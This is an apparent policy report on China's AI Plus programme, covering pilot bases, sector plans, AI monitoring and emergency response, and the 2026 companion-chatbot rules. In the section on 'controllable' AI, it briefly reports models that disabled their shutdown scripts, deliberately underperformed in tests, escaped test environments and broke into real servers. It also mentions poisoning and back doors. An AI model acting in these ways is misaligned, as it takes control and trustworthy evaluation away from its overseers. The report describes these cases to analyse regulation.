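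| Geographic information | Deqing, near Huzhou | Supplies standard map and location data |
| Petrochemicals | Ningbo | Tests models in working plants |
| Metallurgy | Nanjing | Launched in June 2026 |
| Industrial software | Jinan | Under construction in December 2026 |
| Home furnishings and appliances | Qingdao | Launched in October 2026 |

Different kinds of organisation run the bases. The earth science base relies on Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, and the geographic base relies on a laboratory that the Ministry of Natural Resources set up with the province. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building the industrial software base and plans 20 demonstration projects. One of the people in charge of the robot base also chairs Hangzhou Gaoxin Kechuang, a local technology group.

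The bases also draw on several sources of funding. 浙江日报 explains that their equipment is expensive to maintain, and that a base can neither rely on government funds alone nor operate as an ordinary business. The robot base is trying to attract private capital, and the petrochemical base sells packages of models and hardware.

The petrochemical base also has the clearest agreement with companies. Chemical plants hesitate to use AI because a wrong decision at high temperature and pressure could cause an explosion, and they do not want to give their data to outsiders. So the plant keeps its data and opens part of its operations to the base. They train a model together, share the intellectual property, and divide any income from sales under a contract. During tests, a person still takes the final action. The base says the models clearly raised efficiency, but 浙江日报 gives no figures.

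The culture and tourism base has completed one tool, a "health doctor" for old buildings. Old timber buildings need regular checks, which experienced craftsmen used to do by looking up at the beams or climbing scaffolding. The base trained the tool on labelled pictures of damage, specialist literature, inspection images and repair records. An ordinary user can now upload a photograph of a crack or a patch of rot and receive a diagnosis with advice on upkeep. In 新华网's *这些展板里，藏着AI发展“下一站”的答案* (2026), the person in charge says that letting the algorithm screen buildings first has made the work much more efficient. A missed fault matters more here than a slow inspection, but the report includes no count of faults missed or buildings checked.

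The medical base is setting up a more serious way of testing, in a centre where nearly 300 senior hospital doctors from 64 specialties design the tests. They can check, for example, whether a model that finds early stomach cancer in scans is as accurate with other patients and scanners. But the base also runs an online catalogue of medical AI products, and it has built a computing service with a leading company so that hospitals can use tested products on demand. If the base earns money from a product, it has a reason to pass it. The robot base avoids part of this conflict of interest because it makes no robots itself, so it is better placed to write standards for the companies that do.

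徐 and 潘 (2026) raised other doubts in *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a November article in the state-run Economic Daily. They found that bases were already duplicating one another's roles and that many had unclear business models. They blamed weak links with industry and with what companies need. They advised places with little industry to use a neighbour's base instead of buying a full set of equipment. This is sensible, but local leaders get more credit for opening a base than for sending companies to the next city.

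The October 2026 guidelines do not define "high-value". MIIT has published a list of over 1,000 high-value uses in 20 industries, including petrochemicals, steel, cars and consumer electronics. Experts quoted in China Business Herald say that a high-value use should meet a real business need, bring benefits that other companies can repeat, and be possible with current technology.

### Four plans for single sectors

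Ministries had already written plans for several sectors before the guidelines appeared. The table compares four of these plans, including the software plan that MIIT issued on 11 September 2026.

| Sector and date | Issued by | Main targets | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, 2025 | NDRC and National Energy Administration | By 2027: at least 5 specialised models in deep use and 10 demonstration projects, 100 typical uses, 100 technical standards | Safe and reliable operation of the energy system; secure supply |
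| Manufacturing, December 2025 | MIIT and seven other agencies | By 2027: 3 to 5 general models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses | Protect models and training data, reduce hallucinations, monitor risks and share information about them |
| Education, April 2026 | Ministry of Education and four other agencies | By 2030: AI education at every stage of schooling | Safer applications; AI "for good" |
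| Software, September 2026 | MIIT | By 2028: AI coding tools and platforms in 20,000 larger software firms, 100 upgrade projects, 100 flagship agent applications, at least 5 open-source projects | Controllable behaviour and traceable actions in software products |

The manufacturing plan has the most detailed safety provisions. The eight agencies want better protection against data theft and inputs designed to fool a model. MIIT is to write standards for grading AI by risk, testing it and responding to emergencies, along with guidelines for reporting risks. Most of this is work for officials and researchers. Factory owners get no new legal duties until a regulator makes the finished standards compulsory.

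In the energy plan's general requirements, translated in CSET's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy*, *anquan* (safety or security) mostly concerns a stable supply of power. A faulty model, a cyberattack or a shortage of coal could each cause a power cut, and each needs a different remedy. CSET points out that the plan covers AI for the energy industry but not how to generate enough electricity for AI. The two agencies did call for coordinating computing with electricity, which is a first step but does not add generating capacity.

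The education plan's goals are harder to check, because its overall aims for 2030 have no numbers and use phrases such as a pattern that has "basically taken shape". The ministries' own notice dates the plan to 2 April 2026. According to CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, the ministries want AI to help decide where to build schools and which subjects universities should offer, and to make classroom surveillance of teachers and students more effective. A classroom camera system could do harm even if it worked perfectly, and a test for technical faults would miss that risk.

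The software plan deals most directly with agents. MIIT announced it on its official social media account, which National Business Daily quotes. The ministry expects software to move from responding to commands to taking action. In Science and Technology Daily's *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发* (2026), Wang Weiwei, a deputy head of MIIT's information technology department, says products should have "controllable" behaviour and be traceable throughout.

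Traceability matters when an agent makes a mistake, such as ordering 10,000 valves instead of 1,000. If the software has logged every step, an engineer can find out whether the error came from the user's instruction, a wrong figure in the stock system or the model itself. A log does not stop the order, so the agent also needs limits, such as a rule that a person must approve any purchase above a certain price. MIIT also wants industrial agents whose behaviour others can verify, and app stores that review agents and their add-on skills before offering them.

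Officials will probably meet most of the numerical targets. They choose which agents count as "flagship", and an industrial agent can be anything from a small program that answers questions about a manual to one that runs a production line. Coding tools are also spreading so fast that 20,000 software firms might well adopt them by 2028 even without a plan. The energy agencies' target of 100 technical standards is more useful because other companies can apply a standard once it exists, though its usefulness also depends on what the standards contain.

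### Follow-up in October and November

On 16 October 2026, a week after the guidelines appeared, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council executive meeting that heard a progress report on AI Plus. According to Xinhua, the meeting said practical use should drive innovation, taking advantage of China's wide range of industries and its engineering skills. It called for joint research, more pilot testing and better matching of suppliers with customers, mainly in the real economy. It also called for coordinating computing with electricity, and for safety rules that vary by industry and level of risk.

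The economist Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, suggested an order of priority in National Business Daily. Pan would begin with advanced manufacturing, where AI can inspect products, predict breakdowns, schedule production and save energy. Connected cars would come next, because driving produces data that improves the systems, followed by public services such as health care. Pan argues against competing over model size. Pan's view is close to the official position, as one would expect from a ministry adviser, but the manufacturing uses are also among the easiest to measure, since a factory can compare how many faulty parts it shipped before and after installing a camera.

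At a news conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described the approach as "point, line and surface". The points are single uses, starting with mining, work at height and disaster relief. The lines are industries, where pilot bases will deal with problems that many companies share. The surface is policy, including plans for key industries and a guide to classifying AI uses. Xinhua also reported promises of faster work on a general AI law and of "sandboxes", where companies can try products under a regulator's supervision.

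Xinhua's English report translates work at height as "aerial work", which could suggest drones, but the Chinese term means jobs such as repairing towers and cleaning tall buildings. This work is dangerous, as are mining and rescue, so AI could be worth using in all three even if it saved no time or money.

At the same conference, Ren Zhongbao, another deputy head of that department, said the output of new "pillar" industries could exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. This figure measures the size of the industries the state favours, not how well other businesses use AI.

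Official figures on AI adoption in Chinese industry differ widely. The NDRC says AI's overall penetration rate in key industries has passed 80 percent. But only a little over 30 percent of manufacturers with at least 20 million yuan in annual revenue had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). If both figures counted companies in the same way, adoption would have had to more than double in eleven months. The NDRC probably counts an industry, or one stage of its production, as soon as AI is in use somewhere within it. A mining industry in which one mine in ten used AI could then count as reached. Either way, the 80 percent figure does not measure progress toward the 2025 plan's adoption target.

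Factory counts show a similar gap between wide and deep use. CGTN (2026) reported in April that China had more than 8,200 "advanced" smart factories, over 500 "excellence"-level ones and 15 flagships, so most were at the lowest of the three levels. Many of the tools that count towards these grades, such as computer-controlled machines, existed long before today's AI.

China Business Herald cites statistics that nearly half of AI Plus applications are stuck at the pilot stage. To move them past it, MIIT has held nearly 30 events that matched more than 5,000 companies with suppliers or customers. It has also helped set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan and supported work on almost 200 technical standards. MIIT's list of 1,000 high-value uses isn't directly comparable with the manufacturing plan's target of 500, because the list describes uses that companies could adopt, while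 the target is for uses that have spread.

### The risk to jobs

AI Plus is meant to raise output per worker, and a company can do that by selling more or by employing fewer people. One objection is that offices and factories will need far fewer workers, as the blueberry farm in Hebei now does, and that those who lose their jobs will not find other work. The October guidelines include measures on training and skills but do not mention employment.

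On 23 October, Xinhua reported that the State Council's General Office had issued separate guidelines on AI and employment. They contain 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs, making the use of AI friendlier to employment, teaching digital skills, improving job services, protecting workers, and monitoring risks. Officials are to train people for AI work, help workers who have to change jobs, and strengthen social insurance for those without a regular employer. They are also to set up systems to assess the risks to employment when organisations adopt AI and to give early warning of job losses.

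The 18 tasks, like the October guidelines, are instructions to officials and do not bind employers, so a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot breaks no rule in them. The risk assessments could become binding in practice if ministries made them a condition for subsidies or approvals. Their effect would then depend on who carries them out and whether a bad result could delay a project. The task on protecting people who work alongside machines could also lead to binding rules, for example on the pace of work.

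For now, employers' duties come from older law. Under the Labour Contract Law, a company that plans to lay off at least 20 people, or a tenth of its staff, must explain its reasons to the union or the workforce 30 days ahead and report the plan to the labour authorities. The law allows layoffs for "major technological innovation" if the company has first tried to change the workers' contracts. It therefore slows mass layoffs caused by AI but does not prevent them, and it does little for young people whom a company never hires.

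Officials have two arguments for AI Plus that are better than those in the guidelines. One is that machines can make up for a shrinking workforce. This is persuasive over several decades but less persuasive for the next few years. MIIT wants AI coding tools in 20,000 software firms by 2028, and a labour shortage in 2045 will do little to help a programmer who loses a job that year. The software plan does include a task on employment-friendly development, which suggests that the ministry sees the problem.

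The other argument is that AI creates work. Xinhua cites Maimai, a recruitment platform, where new AI-related job advertisements in the "new economy" rose by 789 percent in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier. Without the starting number, the increase could mean thousands of jobs or millions, and not every advertisement leads to a hire. The figure also leaves out the jobs that disappeared over the same months. At the November news conference, the NDRC promised to add model trainers and data labellers to the national list of occupations, which makes it easier to set skill standards and certify workers. Some displaced workers could learn to label data fairly quickly, but AI can already do part of that job.

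## Monitoring, warning and emergency response for AI

Measure 10 ends with an instruction to officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". By December 2026 China had parts of all three systems, but most came from older law on computer networks. The binding rules written for AI dealt mainly with services open to the public. If an AI agent injured someone inside a power company, the aftermath would fall mainly under cybersecurity and workplace-accident law.

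### Where the wording comes from

Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. At another session, in April 2025, he added the three systems, and the October 2026 guidelines repeat his 2025 sentence almost word for word. The State Council had already included the systems in point 14 of the 2025 AI Plus plan.

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi listed laws and regulations alongside the three systems and said AI must remain "always under human control", according to Xinhua. The October guidelines include neither point, so a ministry cannot cite measure 10 as an order to write an AI law. The omissions may only be for brevity, since the NDRC promised faster work on such a law less than a month later.

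The clause on AI governance in measure 15 creates no new powers either. The next words in Xinhua's full text may matter more, because they call for departments to supervise jointly. The CAC, MIIT, the police and sector regulators share responsibility for AI, and the guidelines do not specify which of them should lead the three systems.

### What "controllable" covers

Chinese officials use "controllable" in at least three senses, and an AI system can meet one of them while failing the others.

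One sense concerns content. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before it opens to the public. Under the national standard for these assessments, developers are to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful, and at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must pass. Chongqing's two "binding" safety goals use the same thresholds. Of the 31 risks listed in the standard, eight come under the heading of violating "socialist core values", and only two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in demanding uses such as medicine and automatic control.

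"Controllable" can also mean that no foreign government can cut off the supply. Officials used "secure and controllable" in this sense in the mid-2010s, when they wanted banks to buy less foreign equipment. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, still lists losing chips, software and services to export controls as a safety risk. The technology news site Forkast found the same idea in the government's policy on agents, which promotes compatibility with Chinese operating systems and models.

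The sense closest to everyday English is that people can direct and stop an AI system. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, or deliberately did worse in tests to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. Phoenix, a Chinese news site, linked China's plans to two such cases in 2026. During a test, an OpenAI model broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found three intrusions by its Claude models in more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

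Neither buying Chinese chips nor filtering content helps prevent this kind of failure. An agent can open the wrong valve without producing any text that a filter would block.

### Monitoring

The CAC monitors AI mainly through filing requirements. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them within ten working days of starting the service. The 2023 measures extended this requirement to generative AI, and a company that builds a public application on someone else's filed model has to register the application.

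Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have had to carry a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible or audible one. Platforms must check the metadata and mark suspected AI content. Investigators can sometimes use the labels to trace content, such as a fake video, to the service that made it. The labels don't help with an agent that changes a machine's settings, because it publishes no content.

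Police inspections give the best evidence of how well this works. On 6 December 2026 National Business Daily published findings from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau, which had organised checks of filed and registered models and services that year. Most operators were still putting their resources into reducing wrong outputs from their models, and had no verifiable control over where data went or how anyone used it. Some had bought security equipment and left it idle. The bureau said that filing lets a service onto the market but does not prove it safe, and that using a filed model does not excuse a company from doing its own assessment. Another agency runs the filing system, so the police have little reason to flatter it, but they did not say how many companies they checked or how many failed.

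The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives monitoring a firmer legal basis. A new article on AI directs the state to improve ethics norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, and to support algorithms, training data and computing power. The article does not require developers to carry out any specific tests.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical centre, says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. In a report dated January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, similarly described defences for AI as still exploratory and said that testing had become harder.

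### Warning

Under the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC coordinates a national network security warning system, and departments in charge of critical sectors run their own. MIIT also has a platform for sharing threat information. In February 2026, MIIT warned that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, could expose badly configured systems to attack. In April, an industry alliance published advice for companies on deploying, using and retiring such agents, according to GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026).

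This system suits ordinary software flaws. A supplier that learns of a vulnerability in a network product must report it to MIIT within two days, and the danger mostly passes once users install a patch. But a model that hides its abilities from testers may have no single faulty line of code to report or fix.

A warning system also needs a common scale for grading risk, but China now has at least two. TC260 grades AI risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and how widely people use it. An industry standard that took effect on 1 November 2026 grades them mainly by potential harm. Yicai reports that CAICT and 22 other organisations wrote the standard, and that it has four grades. A small financial loss counts as low risk, and the shutdown of an organisation's key business counts as severe. Under the standard, models should also be independently audited, but the "T" in its number,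 YD/T 7173-2026, means that it is recommended, not mandatory.

Ethics reviews are meant to catch dangers before a product exists. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require a second review, by outside experts, of research on highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. Beijing News reported in August 2026 that MIIT was organising trials of AI ethics review in several cities. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists new ethics guidelines as one of three regulatory developments in July, alongside those on agents and companion chatbots. Reviewers of a research plan can question whether a machine should make a decision at all, but they cannot know what the machine will do two years later with different data.

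No binding rule requires developers to alert the government when a new model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack by itself. According to Phoenix, the Chinese and American leaders agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a line of communication for AI incidents, which could carry warnings from abroad.

### Emergency response

China has more experience handling emergencies than testing models, and its emergency rules are stricter. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to have emergency plans and to act on them at once when an incident occurs. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour, and most other companies must report them to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. The national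 emergency plan that the Party and the State Council revised in early 2025 also mentions AI safety.

AI can also help with the response. In November, an NDRC official said a Chinese model had recently helped handle an international security incident, with good results, Eastmoney reported. The official did not name the incident.

The hardest emergency to handle would involve a dangerous model that anyone can download. Regulators can order a company to switch off a model it runs on its own servers. But TC260 points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-source model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Chinese models have been downloaded billions of times worldwide, so a recall would miss most copies. Official policy still strongly supports open source, so testing before release is the last chance to stop such a model.

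### When an agent causes harm at a power company

In a hypothetical case, a city's power company lets an AI agent reroute electricity around faults. The agent relies on an outdated maintenance record and switches on a line where a crew is working. A worker is injured, and the surge cuts power to a district.

| What has to happen | Who must do it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Control-room and network staff | Cybersecurity Law: monitor networks and keep logs for at least six months |
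| Report the blackout | Staff to the grid dispatcher and their managers; the company to the energy regulator's local office and the local safety authority | 2011 regulation on power accidents |
| Report the injury | The head of the company, within one hour, to the local safety authority | 2007 regulation on workplace accidents |
| Report a serious network incident | The company, within one hour if the system is critical infrastructure, to the energy regulator and the police | 2025 incident-reporting measures |
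| Stop the agent | The company; regulators can order a halt | Cybersecurity Law and Work Safety Law |
| Answer for the harm | The company and its managers; possibly the supplier | Work Safety Law, Cybersecurity Law and Civil Code |

None of these rules is specific to AI. The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI internally without offering it to the public, so the agent needs no filing. The reporting measures do apply, because they cover harm from software defects as well as attacks. A factory with the same kind of agent would usually have four hours instead of one to report a network incident, but the rule on injuries would be the same.

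The policy closest to the case is the opinions on agents that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT published on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as China's first attempt to govern agents in their own right. According to Forkast, users must keep the right to know what an agent is doing and the final say over its actions. Forkast calls the opinions a regulation that "mandates" such control, but opinions cannot by themselves bind the power company.

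NDRC rules on power control systems, in force since January 2025, might have prevented the accident. They require companies to keep the networks that control equipment apart from office networks, with special devices between them, so an agent on the office side should not be able to switch on a line. The danger comes when a company puts the agent inside the control network to reroute power faster than people can by hand.

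Finding the cause could take much longer than reporting the blackout. Network logs may show that a command came from the agent's account but not which record the agent relied on. Stopping the agent could also be risky if staff are out of practice at its job, so the company needs both an off switch and people who can take over.

The power company would pay first. For an ordinary accident, the Work Safety Law allows fines of 300,000 to 1 million yuan. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan if a company's neglect of its security duties causes critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. Work-injury insurance should cover the crew member regardless of who was at fault. The power company could then sue the supplier for breach of contract or for a defective product, although the law is unsettled on how far product liability covers software.

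Other power companies may be using the same agent. The supplier has to tell MIIT if the cause was a security hole, but no rule clearly requires it to warn its other customers if the agent misjudged which record to trust.

### Severe risks or social stability

Analysts disagree about whether China's rules are a serious attempt to prevent AI from escaping human control or mainly a way to police its output. Their views depend largely on whether they look at official statements and voluntary frameworks or at binding rules.

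*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the statements as evidence of real concern. It quotes Xi's call in Shanghai to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. It wants an international agreement and collected statements that point towards one, so the memo is better evidence of what Chinese leaders are willing to say than of what regulators enforce.

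The governance frameworks are stronger evidence, because each version is more specific than the last. The first, from 2024, mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a declaration of goals and principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0, from September 2025. TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, adding an appendix on managing the risks of agents and warning that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

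Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework's attention to agents and robots a "structural shift". In an interview excerpted in Li's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen explains that an agent's online actions now have effects in the physical world. Wen also says that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. They have a reason to, because the CAC guided the framework's development and two of its research bodies took part, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

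Chinese academics are also writing about severe risks. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report on the changing risks of an "age of superintelligence" for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Other observers are more sceptical. Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, writes that China's earlier AI regulations focused mainly on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on ethics or autonomous agents. In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese policy documents, dismisses talk of an AI apocalypse as a distraction and describes Chinese leaders as more interested in how AI can help build a country guided by Xi Jinping Thought. The testing gaps that Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre identified also suggest that practice lags behind the frameworks.

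The sceptics are more accurate about the binding rules as they stood in December 2026. Under the 2023 measures, duties begin when a company offers a service to the public. The escapes that TC260 describes happened during tests, before any public release. A Chinese laboratory could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without filing it. Cybersecurity and criminal law would apply if the model broke into somebody's computers, but only after the harm had begun.

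The concern about severe risks may be meant for domestic audiences as well as foreign ones. TC260 wrote its framework in both Chinese and English and devoted much of it to engineering, including agents' permissions, memory and tools. Regulators may also want to try methods as voluntary measures before making them law. If they required tests for dangerous abilities and could delay models that failed, that would be an early sign that they were serious.

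### Follow-up since October

As of early December 2026, no ministry appears to have issued a document specifically to implement the last sentence of measure 10. The industry standard on risk management took effect three weeks after the guidelines appeared, but MIIT had approved it in July. The police made their findings under existing inspection powers and accompanied them with advice to companies.

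China's market regulator said on 24 November that China and several other countries had drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The guideline covers deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone plants bad data to corrupt a model. It is a proposed international standard, so it would not bind Chinese companies even if other countries approved it.

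The NDRC's promises on 3 November were broader. It wants faster work on an AI law, safety standards that cover a model's whole life, regular reviews of the rules and transition periods for companies. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, noted the next day that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. According to Phoenix, developers and operators will also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If legislators require them to tell customers as well as regulators, the supplier in the power company case would have to warn its agent's other users.

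## The July 2026 rules on companion chatbots

China still had no general AI law in December 2026, but it already had binding rules for chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a relative. The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, or companion rules, took effect on 15 July 2026. They protect adults as well as children, and they treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm in itself, even if everything the chatbot writes is legal. China's largest AI apps withdrew their user-made characters by 15 July. Some smaller apps kept offering content that the rules forbid, and as of early December no regulator appears to have announced a penalty under the rules.

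Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an American legal analysis, cites industry estimates that China's AI companion market reached 50 billion yuan (about 7.4 billion dollars) in 2025 and could exceed 120 billion yuan by 2027. Users aged 18 to 24 account for about 65 percent of the market.

### From the draft to the final text

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. On 10 April 2026 it issued the final text with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. Both versions have 32 articles, but the agencies changed many provisions.

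The definition of a companion service caused the most uncertainty. The draft covered any AI product for the public that imitated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. Almost any modern chatbot could fit that description, since it will sympathize with a user who mentions a rejected job application. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the burden of the rules would depend on whether they covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The Chinese law firm Han Kun also thought that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported a heated discussion among Chinese AI developers and commentators.

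In the final text, the agencies limited the rules to "sustained" emotional interaction and listed kinds of service that the rules do not cover. The table shows these and the other main changes.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions for tools |
| Users who say they will harm themselves | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
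| Minors | Companionship allowed if a guardian consents | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other services under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people | Guidance, risk warnings and help |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines created by the rules | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

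The narrower scope fits the aims of AI Plus. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told Beijing News that separating tools from companions avoids blanket control and leaves software for work, teaching and research free to develop. Cost probably explains why the human takeover requirement disappeared. An app with millions of users would have needed trained staff at all hours, and they would have read users' most private conversations.

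The final text is stricter in other respects. The draft allowed a 15-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with a parent's permission. The final text doesn't allow this even with permission, although the same teenager can use other kinds of companion without a parent's permission. The draft also barred companies from making dependence a design goal. The agencies kept that provision and added inducing dependence to the list of banned activities.

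### What counts as "sustained emotional interaction"

Under Article 2 of the final text, the rules apply when a company uses AI to offer the public in China a service that imitates a natural person's personality, thinking and communication style and provides sustained emotional interaction. Such interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support, in text, images, sound or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the final text in full.

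A hypothetical appliance maker's customer service bot calls itself Xiao Lin, apologises for a broken fridge, makes a small joke and books a repair. The bot imitates a person and shows some feeling, but the exchange is about the fridge and ends with the booking. When the customer returns, the bot looks up the order and doesn't ask about the customer's mood. It falls outside the companion rules, though it still has to follow the general rules on generative AI. The maker could lose the exemption if it had Xiao Lin write to lonely customers every evening to ask about their day, because calling a product "customer service" is not enough to exempt it.

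A work assistant is harder to classify. Suppose an office worker uses one to edit reports and mentions that her marriage is ending. The assistant writes a kind sentence and goes back to the report. This exchange is emotional but not sustained. Later, the developer adds long-term memory and a warmer personality, and the assistant begins to ask each morning how she slept, remember what her husband said last week and assure her that it will always be there. It is now a companion under Article 2, even if she still spends most of her time on reports.

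Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, described this kind of change in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). In Zhang's view, "sustained" is the key word, and a tool that quietly acquires "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion breaks the rules. The developer should have carried out a safety assessment before adding the features. It would also need to check users' ages, ask for emergency contacts and remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.

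Even if the developer changes nothing, the worker could start confiding in the assistant every day, and a model trained to be supportive would respond supportively. Article 2 is about the service a company provides, which suggests that a user's feelings alone do not turn a tool into a companion. But it doesn't require the company to have intended companionship, so a developer who knows that thousands of people use the product this way cannot be sure of being exempt. Limiting what the assistant remembers about users' private lives would reduce the risk but make the assistant less helpful.

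Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover foreign services. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules are unlikely to cover providers outside China, because the text, unlike the 2023 measures on generative AI, does not mention them. Han Kun, commenting on the draft, read the phrase "the public within the territory", which is also in the final rules, as wide enough to cover a service offered from abroad. Latham & Watkins also thinks the rules probably don't cover services for a company's internal use.

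### Banned activities

Article 8 first bans content that Chinese regulators already forbid elsewhere, such as pornography, rumours and calls for subversion. It also bans content that encourages suicide, abuses the user, or coaxes out secrets and personal information. Companies must avoid anything that might lead minors to copy dangerous acts or develop extreme emotions.

The most distinctive rules are the bans on inducing dependence and on emotional manipulation. A company may not pander to users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. A virtual boyfriend who says he will feel abandoned unless the user buys a premium subscription would be a fairly clear case of manipulation.

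Dependence is harder to prove, partly because it is unclear whether Article 8 requires a regulator to show both dependence and damage to real relationships, or just one of them. Latham & Watkins joins the two with "and", while Just Security's paraphrase uses "or". If both are required, the ban would protect a married user better than someone with no close friends or family, even though a companion app could harm that person at least as much.

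Article 10 also bars companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. An internal document showing that a company rewards staff for keeping lonely users online longer could be useful evidence of such a goal, and inspectors could find it without diagnosing any users.

### Minors, reminders and crises

Article 14 forbids virtual partners, virtual relatives and similar intimate relationships for anyone under 18. For other human-like services, companies need a guardian's consent if the child is under 14. They must offer a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

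All of this depends on knowing which users are children. Providers must take "effective measures" to identify minors and switch them to the minor mode, and must offer a way to appeal mistakes. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that a provider should check again if a user who passed the first age test behaves like a child. Real-name registration makes identifying minors easier in China than in most countries, but Just Security notes that children can register with an adult's phone or identity number.

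Companies must tell every user that they are interacting with an AI. Under Article 18, they must display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, if a user shows signs of excessive dependence. The article also requires them to remind all users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. The text does not limit this two-hour reminder to dependent users, although Latham & Watkins' summary lists it among the duties towards them.

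Article 19 requires services to give users an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University explains the concern in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), citing foreign research that found chatbots may make users feel guilty when they try to say goodbye, which prolongs the conversation and can contribute to addiction.

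Article 13 sets two levels of crisis duties. If a provider finds that a user is in extreme distress, its chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The financial provision could help a pensioner who tells a chatbot that she is about to send her savings to a stranger.

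### Data, assessments and penalties

Companion chatbots collect unusually private data because people confide in them. Article 16 requires security measures such as encryption and access controls. Companies may share conversations with third parties only if the law allows it or the person concerned explicitly agrees. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history.

A company also needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from chats. Chinese privacy law counts information about health, finances and religious belief as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. This would cover a user's mention of a depression diagnosis, but usually not of a favourite film. Developers who want to train on conversations therefore have to separate sensitive information from the rest, often within the same message.

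Under Article 22, a provider must assess its own safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator once it has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Whatever its size, a provider must also carry out an assessment when it launches a service, adds a companion feature or makes major technical changes, or when there are risks to national security or the public interest. The report covers topics including training data, crisis handling, users' ages and time online, protection of minors and the elderly, and complaints. Just Security points out that emotional dependence has no heading of its own, so the report may reflect it only through figures such as hours of use.

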